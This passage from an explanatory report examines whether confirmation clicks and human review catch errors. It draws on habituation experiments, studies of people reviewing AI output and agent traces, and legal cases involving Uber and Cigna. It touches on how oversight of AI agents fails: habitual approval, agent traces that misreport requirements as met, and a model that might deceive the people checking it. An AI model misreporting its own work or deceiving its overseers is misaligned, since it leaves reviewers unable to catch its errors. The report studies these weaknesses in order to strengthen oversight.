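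The top row shows that more than half the people who had seen the plain dialog only once missed the change. Seeing a dialog once can hardly create a habit, so their behaviour must have come from years of dismissing pop-ups or from the instructions to be quick.

### Retyping without reading

The 2013 paper also reports an experiment without repetition that included a step much like a confirmation click. People who thought they were reviewing online games reached a site that asked them to install software. The installation dialog looked genuine, but for some participants it named the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft", with zeros in place of the letter o.

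With the plain dialog, 53 of 87 people (61%) installed the software from the false publisher. Another group saw an extra pop-up with instructions to look at the publisher's name and click OK, and 53 of 97 (55%) installed it. That difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .39).

Retyping the publisher's name prevented many mistaken installations, reducing them to 31 of 96, or 32%. It also caused few false refusals. When the publisher was listed as Microsoft, 60% of people installed the software with retyping and 63% without.

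However, everyone in the retyping group who installed the software had first copied the false name by hand, since the dialog did not allow pasting. Eight of those 31 people could not pick the name out of a list afterwards. The other 23 recognised it but had installed the software anyway. Retyping makes people process the characters, but it doesn't ensure that they take in the name or see a reason to stop.

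At the speeds in the repetition experiment, 100 plain dialogs take less than two minutes, while 100 dialogs that require retyping take over 26 minutes. This is another reason to reserve retyping for dangerous actions.

### Three weeks of app permissions

Dozens of dialogs in five minutes is far more than most people face at work. In a slower experiment by Vance and colleagues, 102 students installed apps on their own phones over 15 weekdays. Each day they chose three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

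The students were told to refuse any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these rules. They saw about five warnings a day, and 2,695 of the 7,248 included a forbidden permission.

At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the third week, those who always saw the same style of warning refused only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in colour, symbols or animation still refused 76%. The 21-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .01).

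Some of the decline may have occurred because nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they still read the warnings but decided that the rules didn't matter. But this was true of both groups, and the group with varied warnings remained more careful. This suggests that lost attention explains at least part of the decline, although a warning that keeps changing may also look more serious.

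A break seemed to restore some attention. The odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a day or more without warnings. Vance and colleagues count this as significant, but an ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of about .057. Their companion experiment provides better support. Brain scans and eye tracking of people who viewed 260 warnings a day for five days showed that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the overall decline.

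Responding to a varied prompt takes users less time than retyping. When the names began to move again in Garaialde and colleagues' experiments, people lost the speed they had gained, which was less than half a second per response. But moving a button could also cause wrong clicks, so varying a prompt's appearance is probably safer than varying its controls.

The decline in the app experiment was much steeper than in the New York emergency departments, where most of the dialog's effect remained after two years. One reason may be that clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm. They also had their own reasons to order for the right patient, while the students were following a researcher's rules.

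### Habits that spread to other warnings

People can be used to a warning they have never seen if it looks like something they dismiss every day. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* with 600 online workers who sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue".

Half the participants saw a browser warning after their first picture, before any of these boxes. The others saw it after 14 boxes. Some of the warnings closely resembled the score box and others did not. The percentages here are calculated from the odds in the paper:

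| Warning | Similar to the score box? | Accepted it with no earlier boxes | Accepted it after 14 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site asks for the user's location | Very | 25% | 46% |
| A site asks to install a browser extension | Fairly | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | No | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program file | No | 3% | 3% |

The 14 harmless boxes made people much more likely to give away their location. The effect on browser extensions is less certain. Vance and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the expected direction, and two-tailed tests give p-values of about .016 for the location request and .09 for the extension.

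Tiredness does not seem to explain the change. Participants who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning responded no faster after 14 boxes than after none. Response times to the score box dropped steeply and levelled off after about four boxes, so people had learned very quickly to dismiss it.

The conclusion about similarity is less secure because the warnings differed in more than appearance. Hardly anyone agreed to save a program file even at the start, perhaps because the request had nothing to do with sorting pictures. People also responded to the program-file warning somewhat faster after 14 boxes (p = .021), although the paper treats this as no change.

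Still, the result suggests that an extra confirmation box for a harmless action, besides taking a second of the user's time, may make the user less likely to read the next box that looks the same. A designer who adds a confirmation step to one part of a system can easily overlook that it could weaken existing steps elsewhere.

### Too little time to read

Reviewers can also fail to read because they don't have time. Suppose reading an item takes eight seconds and clicking without reading takes one. A reviewer who must clear 800 items in an hour has 4.5 seconds for each, so the largest share they can read is given by:

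8*a* + 1 × (1 − *a*) = 4.5, so *a* = 0.5

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer can then look at only half the items. With the earlier invented values for detecting and correcting errors (0.7 and 0.9), the catch rate cannot exceed 31.5%. Making the prompt more noticeable would not raise this limit, although a triggered prompt could help the reviewer choose which half to read.

Habit needs a different remedy from time pressure, since a lighter workload alone will not make a reviewer who clicks automatically start reading. The students in the app experiment did not have to decide within a few seconds, yet they accepted risky apps more and more often.

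Most of the other experiments combined repetition with time pressure. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues told people to answer as many dialogs as possible, and participants in the Batman task had ten seconds per picture and were told they would lose five cents for each mistake. Everyone in an experiment faced the same pressure, so it can't explain the differences between groups. But it may have lowered the overall figures. With more time, more than 14% of people might have noticed the change in the plain dialog.

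People who are made to wait before agreeing do not necessarily use the time to read. In another part of the 2013 study, participants saw a game's request for permission to use files on their computer and had to wait either five or ten seconds before they could agree. With the longer wait, the share who gave the game access to all their files fell from 27% to 19%, and the share who agreed to a harmless request fell from 36% to 24%. The longer wait seems to have made people less likely to agree to either request, without helping them tell the two apart, though the groups had only about 35 people each.

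### Whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI

When a reviewer forms an opinion before seeing a system's advice, time pressure could make them more or less likely to follow that advice. A hurried reviewer might adopt the advice to avoid thinking further, or keep their first answer to avoid considering the advice at all, depending on which is easier.

One experiment in pathology measured reliance on AI advice across 560 estimates. Mean reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Whether a difference of 0.06 is reliable depends on how much reliance varied from one estimate to the next. If each condition supplied half the estimates and *s* is the standard deviation, then:

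standard error = *s* × √(1/280 + 1/280) ≈ 0.085 × *s*

The difference is significant at the 5% level only if *s* is below about 0.36. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), *s* can be as high as 0.5. The p-value is about .02 if *s* is 0.3 and about .08 if *s* is 0.4.

This test also treats all 560 estimates as independent, which they are not if the same people made many of them. Some people rely on advice more than others regardless of time pressure, so a better test would compare each person's reliance with and without it. The averages alone are weak evidence that time pressure increases reliance, and any increase they suggest is small.

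Relying more on advice improves the result when the advice is better than the reviewer's own estimate. So to show that time pressure damages review, an experiment has to measure how often people accept *wrong* advice.

### Pressure from money at stake

Busse and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 1,236 people, to test the effect of pressure to perform well, as distinct from pressure to be quick. Participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse messages signed "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had earned if they accepted a message from "Unknown".

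Wrong acceptances, as a share of all choices, were 12 percentage points lower with the smaller bonus (95% confidence interval 7 to 18) and 14 points lower with the larger one (9 to 20) than with no bonus. The money clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show that the larger bonus worked better.

Johnson found no such benefit from higher stakes, perhaps because the images in that experiment were hard to judge. Here, anyone who reads the word "Unknown" can see that they should refuse, so participants mainly needed a reason to look.

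People's own accounts of their attention were a poor guide to how well they did. Of the 784 people who could earn a bonus and answered the question, 87% said the money made them read more carefully. But those who said it made them read *very* carefully finished with an average of 43 cents, compared with 39 cents for those who said it made no difference.

In the same experiment, the rate of wrong acceptances with the plain dialog was about 16 points higher after 20 repetitions than after one. Requiring the mouse movement removed nearly all of this increase, a better result than in the direct repeat of the 2014 study. However, only three of the 41 later dialogs in the group with 20 repetitions had a message that people should refuse, compared with about half in the group with one repetition. People may have stopped looking because they had seen so many dialogs or because there was so seldom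 anything to find. People who review mostly correct work also see many items and seldom find an error.

### Permission prompts in AI agents

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Some agents ask the user for permission before certain actions, usually through a box with options to allow or refuse. This confirmation click can easily become a habit, because the box looks much the same each time, most of the actions are harmless, and the user wants the task finished.

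The Batman experiment suggests that if an agent uses the same box to ask permission to read a file and to delete a folder, approving the harmless requests may train the user to approve the destructive ones. The Batman and app experiments involved browsers and phones, so it is uncertain how strongly their results apply to agents.

As with the 93% of Belgian tax proposals that recipients accepted unchanged, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped checking. If 95% of an agent's actions are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of them. Take 1,000 requests, of which 950 are sound and 50 are not:

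| Reviewer | Unsound actions refused, of 50 | Sound actions refused, of 950 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Catches half the unsound actions | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Refuses one request in 20 at random | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 95% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first three reviewers have the same approval rate, so a developer who knows only that rate can't tell which one catches every unsound action and which one catches only as many as it would by chance.

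The approval rate becomes more informative once someone has independently counted the unsound actions, because a reviewer can catch at most one unsound action per refusal. If 10% of actions are unsound and the user approves 95% of requests, at least half of the unsound actions get through. If only 1% are unsound, the same approval rate means the user refused at least 40 sound actions in every 1,000. A 95% approval rate can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how often the agent's actions are unsound.

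A rising rate is just as ambiguous, since the user may have stopped reading or the agent may have improved. In the app experiment, Vance and colleagues could show that care had declined because they knew which requests were risky. The rules required students to refuse about 37% of the requests, and the researchers could see how many of those each student refused.

If habituation is the problem, an agent's developer can reduce the number of prompts for harmless actions and make the prompts for dangerous ones look different. For the most dangerous actions, the developer could require the user to type the name of the folder or account affected. Fewer prompts also give users more time for each one. But the developer then has to decide in advance which actions are harmless, and if the software classifies a dangerous action as harmless, the user never gets a chance to refuse it.

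## Confirming the output of AI systems

A user who can refuse an AI agent's action still has to know whether the action is right. Doctors can check the name on an order screen against the patient they meant, and taxpayers can compare a pre-filled wage with a payslip. But people often ask an AI system a question because they don't know the answer, so they may read the reply carefully and still be unable to tell that it is wrong. In the earlier formula, detection (*d*) is then the limit, and a prompt that only makes people look (*a*) can't improve the review much.

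Even reviewers with specialist knowledge may not find a good way to use it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check how an AI system had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many experts went through every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as working out what the AI was bad at and looking for errors there.

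### Sensitivity and threshold

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out signs of trouble from everything else. Two measures describe how well someone does this:

- *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones.
- The *threshold* is how much evidence the reviewer needs before saying yes, in this case to the question "Is this output wrong?"

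Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *F* the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. *Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *Z*(50%) is 0 and *Z*(10%) is about −1.28. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these formulas:

sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

A reviewer who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a sensitivity of zero. A reviewer with a high threshold rejects few outputs of either kind.

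In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. The first row below applies those rates to 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The other rows use invented values.

| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Threshold | Wrong outputs rejected, of 50 | Right outputs rejected, of 950 |
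|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the experts | 1.13 | 0.72 | 22 | 95 |
| Readier to object | 1.13 | 0.28 | 31 | 190 |
| Better at telling outputs apart | 2.00 | 0.72 | 31 | 41 |

The last two reviewers stop the same number of errors. But if each rejection takes ten minutes to investigate, the reviewer who is only more willing to object creates about 37 hours of work, while the one with better sensitivity creates 12.

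The experts disagreed with larger errors more often, but they still accepted nearly half of the largest ones. They disagreed with 29% of the planted ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four.

A confirmation click gives reviewers no new information, so it can raise their sensitivity only by getting them to read an output they would have skipped. If a reviewer already reads closely but lacks the knowledge to spot the error, the click can only change how willing they are to object, as the ten-second wait seems to have done in the experiment on game permissions.

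No known experiment compares how well people review the same AI output with and without a bare confirmation click. The closest work concerns when an AI agent should stop for confirmation. In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants were dissatisfied with confirming only at the end, when they had to search through everything the agent had done to find an error. But one participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

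Data from everyday work rarely separate the two measures. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the AI's flags, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned when to trust the AI or become less willing to object to it. The figures alone can't show which, and neither can approval rates for agents.

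### Recommendations and readiness to agree

Benk and Miller tested whether AI recommendations change people's sensitivity or their threshold. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time. One of these saw it alone, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group saw no recommendation but could explore the evidence for competing hypotheses.

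The threshold is how much evidence people needed before saying that the theme was present, so a lower threshold means they said yes more readily. It describes how they judged the puzzle, not the AI. Compared with the group without AI, the threshold fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.21 with the exploration tools and 0.34 with an explanation. It fell by 0.09 when people saw evidence without a recommendation, which could be due to chance (p = .137). The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in sensitivity, which is how well people could tell whether the theme was present.

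This is weaker support for showing evidence alone than it seems. The standard error of each estimate was 0.06, so the falls of 0.09 and 0.19 may not differ. A lower threshold is not necessarily worse, because people without AI were already reluctant to say yes. Exploring the evidence also took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for the recommendation alone.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small text-producing AI model from OpenAI, was least confident. A reviewer ought to be most useful on such questions. They covered subjects such as science, long documents and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Before answering, 46 people without specialist knowledge saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. The researchers compared them with people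 who answered the same 122 questions without this help.

| Model's main answer | Questions | Correct without help | Correct with the two answers | Gain in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

The gain was significant when the model's main answer was right (p = .006) but not when it was wrong (p = .213). The main answer was the one the model gave most often in 20 attempts, so when it was wrong, the other answer on the screen could still be correct.

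Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as overreliance on the model. But the evidence that the help worked better when the model was right is inconclusive, since a rough test of the difference between the two gains gives a p-value of about .09. Without help, people could answer only about one in five of the questions in the bottom row. This suggests that the main obstacle was the difficulty of the questions, and that making people pay more attention would not have removed it.

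Participants adopted 77% of the model's right suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only 0.46. They also tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text.

### Giving the reviewer more to go on

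To raise sensitivity, a system has to show the reviewer something that looks different when the output is wrong. Showing arguments for and against the model's answer might do this, if the argument for a wrong answer is weaker than the argument against it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 192 people. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. After giving each answer, they discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and could change their minds. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on three of each person's four questions.

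Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. They got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for the other participants and 75% for the model alone. The study found no significant benefit to overall accuracy, but a simple calculation gives a confidence interval of about −2 to +10 points for the difference between the two groups, so a useful gain remains possible.

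When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not (p < .001). Recchia and colleagues did not plan this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

It is also unclear whether the arguments improved people's sensitivity. On average, the discussion multiplied the odds that people gave to the model's answer by about 5 without the arguments and by about 2.9 with them. This shift away from the model was not clearly larger when the model was wrong, which suggests that people had become more sceptical of everything it said. But scepticism alone would be expected to reduce accuracy when the model was right, and the researchers found no matching loss.

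Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the discussion. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer by asking in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

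In a second experiment, 106 paid freelancers had much more time to answer 48 similar questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The half who also received the model's suggestions about what to look up got 73% of the questions right, and the other half got 74% (p = .19). GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting all of them would have worked just as well. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. A confirmation click would be very unlikely to make people check an answer more closely than these freelancers did in 20 minutes of research.

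More information can also make people too confident about an agent's work. An agent usually leaves a *trace*, a record of the steps it took. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new way of displaying traces with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent had answered questions by searching the web. The standard display listed its steps and screenshots. The new one added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong.

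| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the table follow from the percentages and averages in the paper. By these counts, participants caught no more errors with the new display, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that they no longer rejected. They found errors faster, but were more confident when they missed one. With 12 people, these results are uncertain. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

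The checklist may have misled people because it relied on the agent's own account, which it made easier to read but did not independently check. If the agent's trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier test of three designs. Participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between designs.

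### Answering before seeing the suggestion

The most demanding form of confirmation requires reviewers to give their own answer before they see the system's. It is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick acceptance to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives other examples, including checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to consider another hypothesis before accepting a diagnosis.

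*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing methods with AI advice. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. The simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing method |
|---|---|---|---|
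| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing methods more than tripled correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did far better on those questions. The methods didn't improve overall accuracy. The percentages imply that accuracy fell by roughly five points when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the benefit. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the methods, so their results don't show that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than, for example, having to wait for it.

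Benk and Miller's experiment gives a rough idea of how much time answering first might add. Their participants took about 20 seconds longer per decision when they explored evidence without a recommendation than when they saw only a recommendation. Over 100 decisions, that is about 33 minutes.

Newer tests of forcing methods have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in medical diagnosis that used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Participants did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' two experiments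 also gave their own answers first, and they still did no better than the model.

People who have already answered may also be too reluctant to change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements from 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's initial judgement, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

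Applying the earlier formulas to these figures and to those from Xu and colleagues gives:

| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Sensitivity | Threshold for rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: saw the AI's answers first | 39% | 23% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Berger and colleagues: AI contradicted their initial judgement | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 |

The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and the second row covers only disagreements. But both groups were about equally poor at telling right advice from wrong, and differed mainly in how readily they rejected advice.

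Berger and colleagues therefore propose a method in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. Across the 10 datasets, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The researchers calculated these results by combining existing answers, so they haven't yet shown how the method performs in a real workplace.

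The method is also worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice, because people working alone often made the same mistakes as the AI. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the method was about 10 points more accurate. An organisation that wants the best average result might choose this method, but one that employs reviewers mainly to stop the AI's errors probably should not.

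### Room for "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether an output is right should be able to pass it to someone who can. If the only options are "confirm" and "reject", they have to guess. Adding an option to pass it on may not be enough, because people rarely admit to being unsure once an AI system has given an answer. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with no money at stake declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, those with AI advice still declined only 7% of the time.

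## When the record shows a review that barely took place

A reviewer who is unsure but clicks "confirm" anyway leaves the same log entry as one who checked every detail. A typical entry might read "user 4471, case 88213, approved, 14:02:07". It shows that someone using that login approved the case at that time. It identifies the reviewer only if people use their own logins, and some clinicians have used a colleague's to get round limits on open records.

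The entry doesn't show whether the reviewer opened, read or understood the file, or whether they could have refused. Perhaps a manager approved every case they rejected, or perhaps rejecting a case meant 20 minutes of paperwork at the end of a shift.

A system can also record details such as which documents the reviewer opened, how long each stayed on screen and what happened to the cases they rejected. These details are better evidence that a review was nominal than that a real one took place, because a reviewer can't have read a file that was never opened but may not have read one that stayed open.

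### How a click shifts the blame

Suppose a benefits office gives one official 600 software-drafted decisions to review each day. One draft wrongly stops a claimant's payments, and the official approves it. When the claimant complains, the office looks up the case and finds the official's name. The managers who set the workload and the company that supplied the software don't appear in the record, although they had more influence over the mistake.

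Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

Sometimes the reviewer is to blame, as when someone with enough time, training and authority clicks through the cases to get home early. To judge whether the reviewer is at fault, an investigator needs to know the working conditions as well as who approved the cases. A log can help the reviewer by showing, for example, that a workload the official did not choose required 600 approvals in an eight-hour day, which left at most 48 seconds for each.

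### Uber's two-person review

An organisation may also point to its reviewers to show that a computer did not decide alone. Uber did this when four drivers challenged the closure of their accounts for alleged fraud. Three were based in the UK and one in Portugal, according to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* summarises Uber's account. Software called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. De Clercq, another law firm, adds that both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. Based on this explanation, Amsterdam's district court accepted in 2021 that the human intervention had been meaningful.

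The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, ruling that Uber had closed three of the four accounts solely by automated processing. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the risk team worked in Kraków and that the court had no examples or figures of the team speaking to a driver before a final decision. Fountain Court Chambers, which takes the drivers' side, quotes the court's view that the reviews were not shown to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

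The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible. An interview can also be a formality, so this is not strong evidence that anyone reconsidered the case, but it is stronger than the evidence Uber had for the other three drivers.

The court found that Uber had not shown that the Kraków team's work made a difference, though it did not find that the team never looked at the files. A company that relies on human review therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did, and a rule that two people must agree is not enough.

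Uber maintained that its human review was meaningful. TaxiPoint's *Uber adamant ‘meaningful human review’ exists following fresh calls* reports Uber's claim that the rulings concerned only a few drivers, whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances. Personnel Today reports that Uber also refused to give the drivers more information, to protect trade secrets. The appeal court did not accept this as a reason to withhold everything. Eurofound, an EU agency, records that a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber in October 2023 for failing to comply with the order.

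A much larger fine in August 2026 was for decisions made with no human involvement at all. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824.99 million over temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent suspensions for low customer ratings.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denied ever automating permanent deactivations and said only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It also said it had ended the two practices in 2021 and 2022, as Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports. If Uber had added a confirmation click to these processes, its records would have shown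 a human decision, but the 2023 judgment suggests that the click would not have been enough.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The accounts of the Uber judgment don't include the time reviewers spent on each driver, but ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal documents with this information for Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

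Cigna called the system PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software compared each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that were not on an approved list. According to former employees, a doctor then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. That would be 0.2 seconds per claim, faster than the average in the documents.

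The workload figures also suggest that little review took place, and they don't depend on measured review times. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, they would have had about 9.5 seconds per claim, too little to open a medical record and compare it with the insurer's policy.

Cost helps explain why anyone would design a review like this. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former executives said processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves, so it was often cheaper for Cigna to pay the claim. Once doctors could sign 50 denials at a time, refusing small claims became worthwhile, and each denial still had a doctor's signature.

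Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden lacked vitamin D, calling the test not medically necessary. The doctor with the 121,000 denials signed the refusal letter. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor examined van Terheyden's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

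One reversal doesn't show how often the denials were wrong, and ProPublica gives no error rate. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. If the list was accurate, most of the denials may have been correct. But a doctor who never opened the files could not have found the exceptions, so the doctors' signatures are not evidence that the list was accurate.

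Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to elaborate and did not answer detailed questions about the number of denials. Cigna also said these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care.

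People questioned by a journalist also disagreed about whether the process was legal, though their answers were not rulings. A former executive said that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea. Dave Jones, formerly California's insurance commissioner, found it hard to believe that a review lasting seconds met the state's requirement for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Maryland's insurance regulator said that if doctors were truly rubber-stamping the software's output, they would find it difficult to comply with state law.

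### What European law asks of the reviewer

The Uber drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on consent must still let people ask for human intervention, state their case and contest the decision.

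A click alone does not take a decision outside Article 22. Metikoš (2023) cites the official European guidelines in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Uber rulings. The guidelines require the intervention to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In the 2023 SCHUFA case on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice considered decisions that depend mainly on a probability calculated by a computer. According to a government letter published by the Dutch parliament, Article 22 can cover such a decision even when a person makes the final choice. A bank employee who reads every application carefully but nearly always follows the score could therefore still be part of an automated decision.

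The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to make these requirements more practical with guidance on meaningful human intervention, which it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, says that human intervention should help organisations decide thoughtfully and avoid accidentally excluding or discriminating against people, but a click made without thought helps with neither.

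The authority describes the guidance as an aid, however. It is not a test that an organisation can formally pass. During the consultation, organisations and experts asked for practical examples, clearer definitions and an explanation of the guidance's legal status, according to *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025).

Some Dutch public bodies may need real review to use their software at all. In automated risk selection, a computer picks the cases that officials should examine. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advises that public bodies can do this without a specific law if they investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand, deal with it and reassess it periodically, and if people can assess the selected cases through meaningful intervention. Officials who just confirm the computer's selection don't meet that last condition. The regulator has since cited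 this advice and its guidance in a letter asking the Dutch tax authority for a plan.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

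A confirmation click doesn't meet these requirements by itself, because it doesn't give the overseer understanding or authority. It also isn't required in most cases. A person could oversee a system by monitoring its results and stepping in when something looks wrong, without approving each decision. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where, with some exemptions, two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

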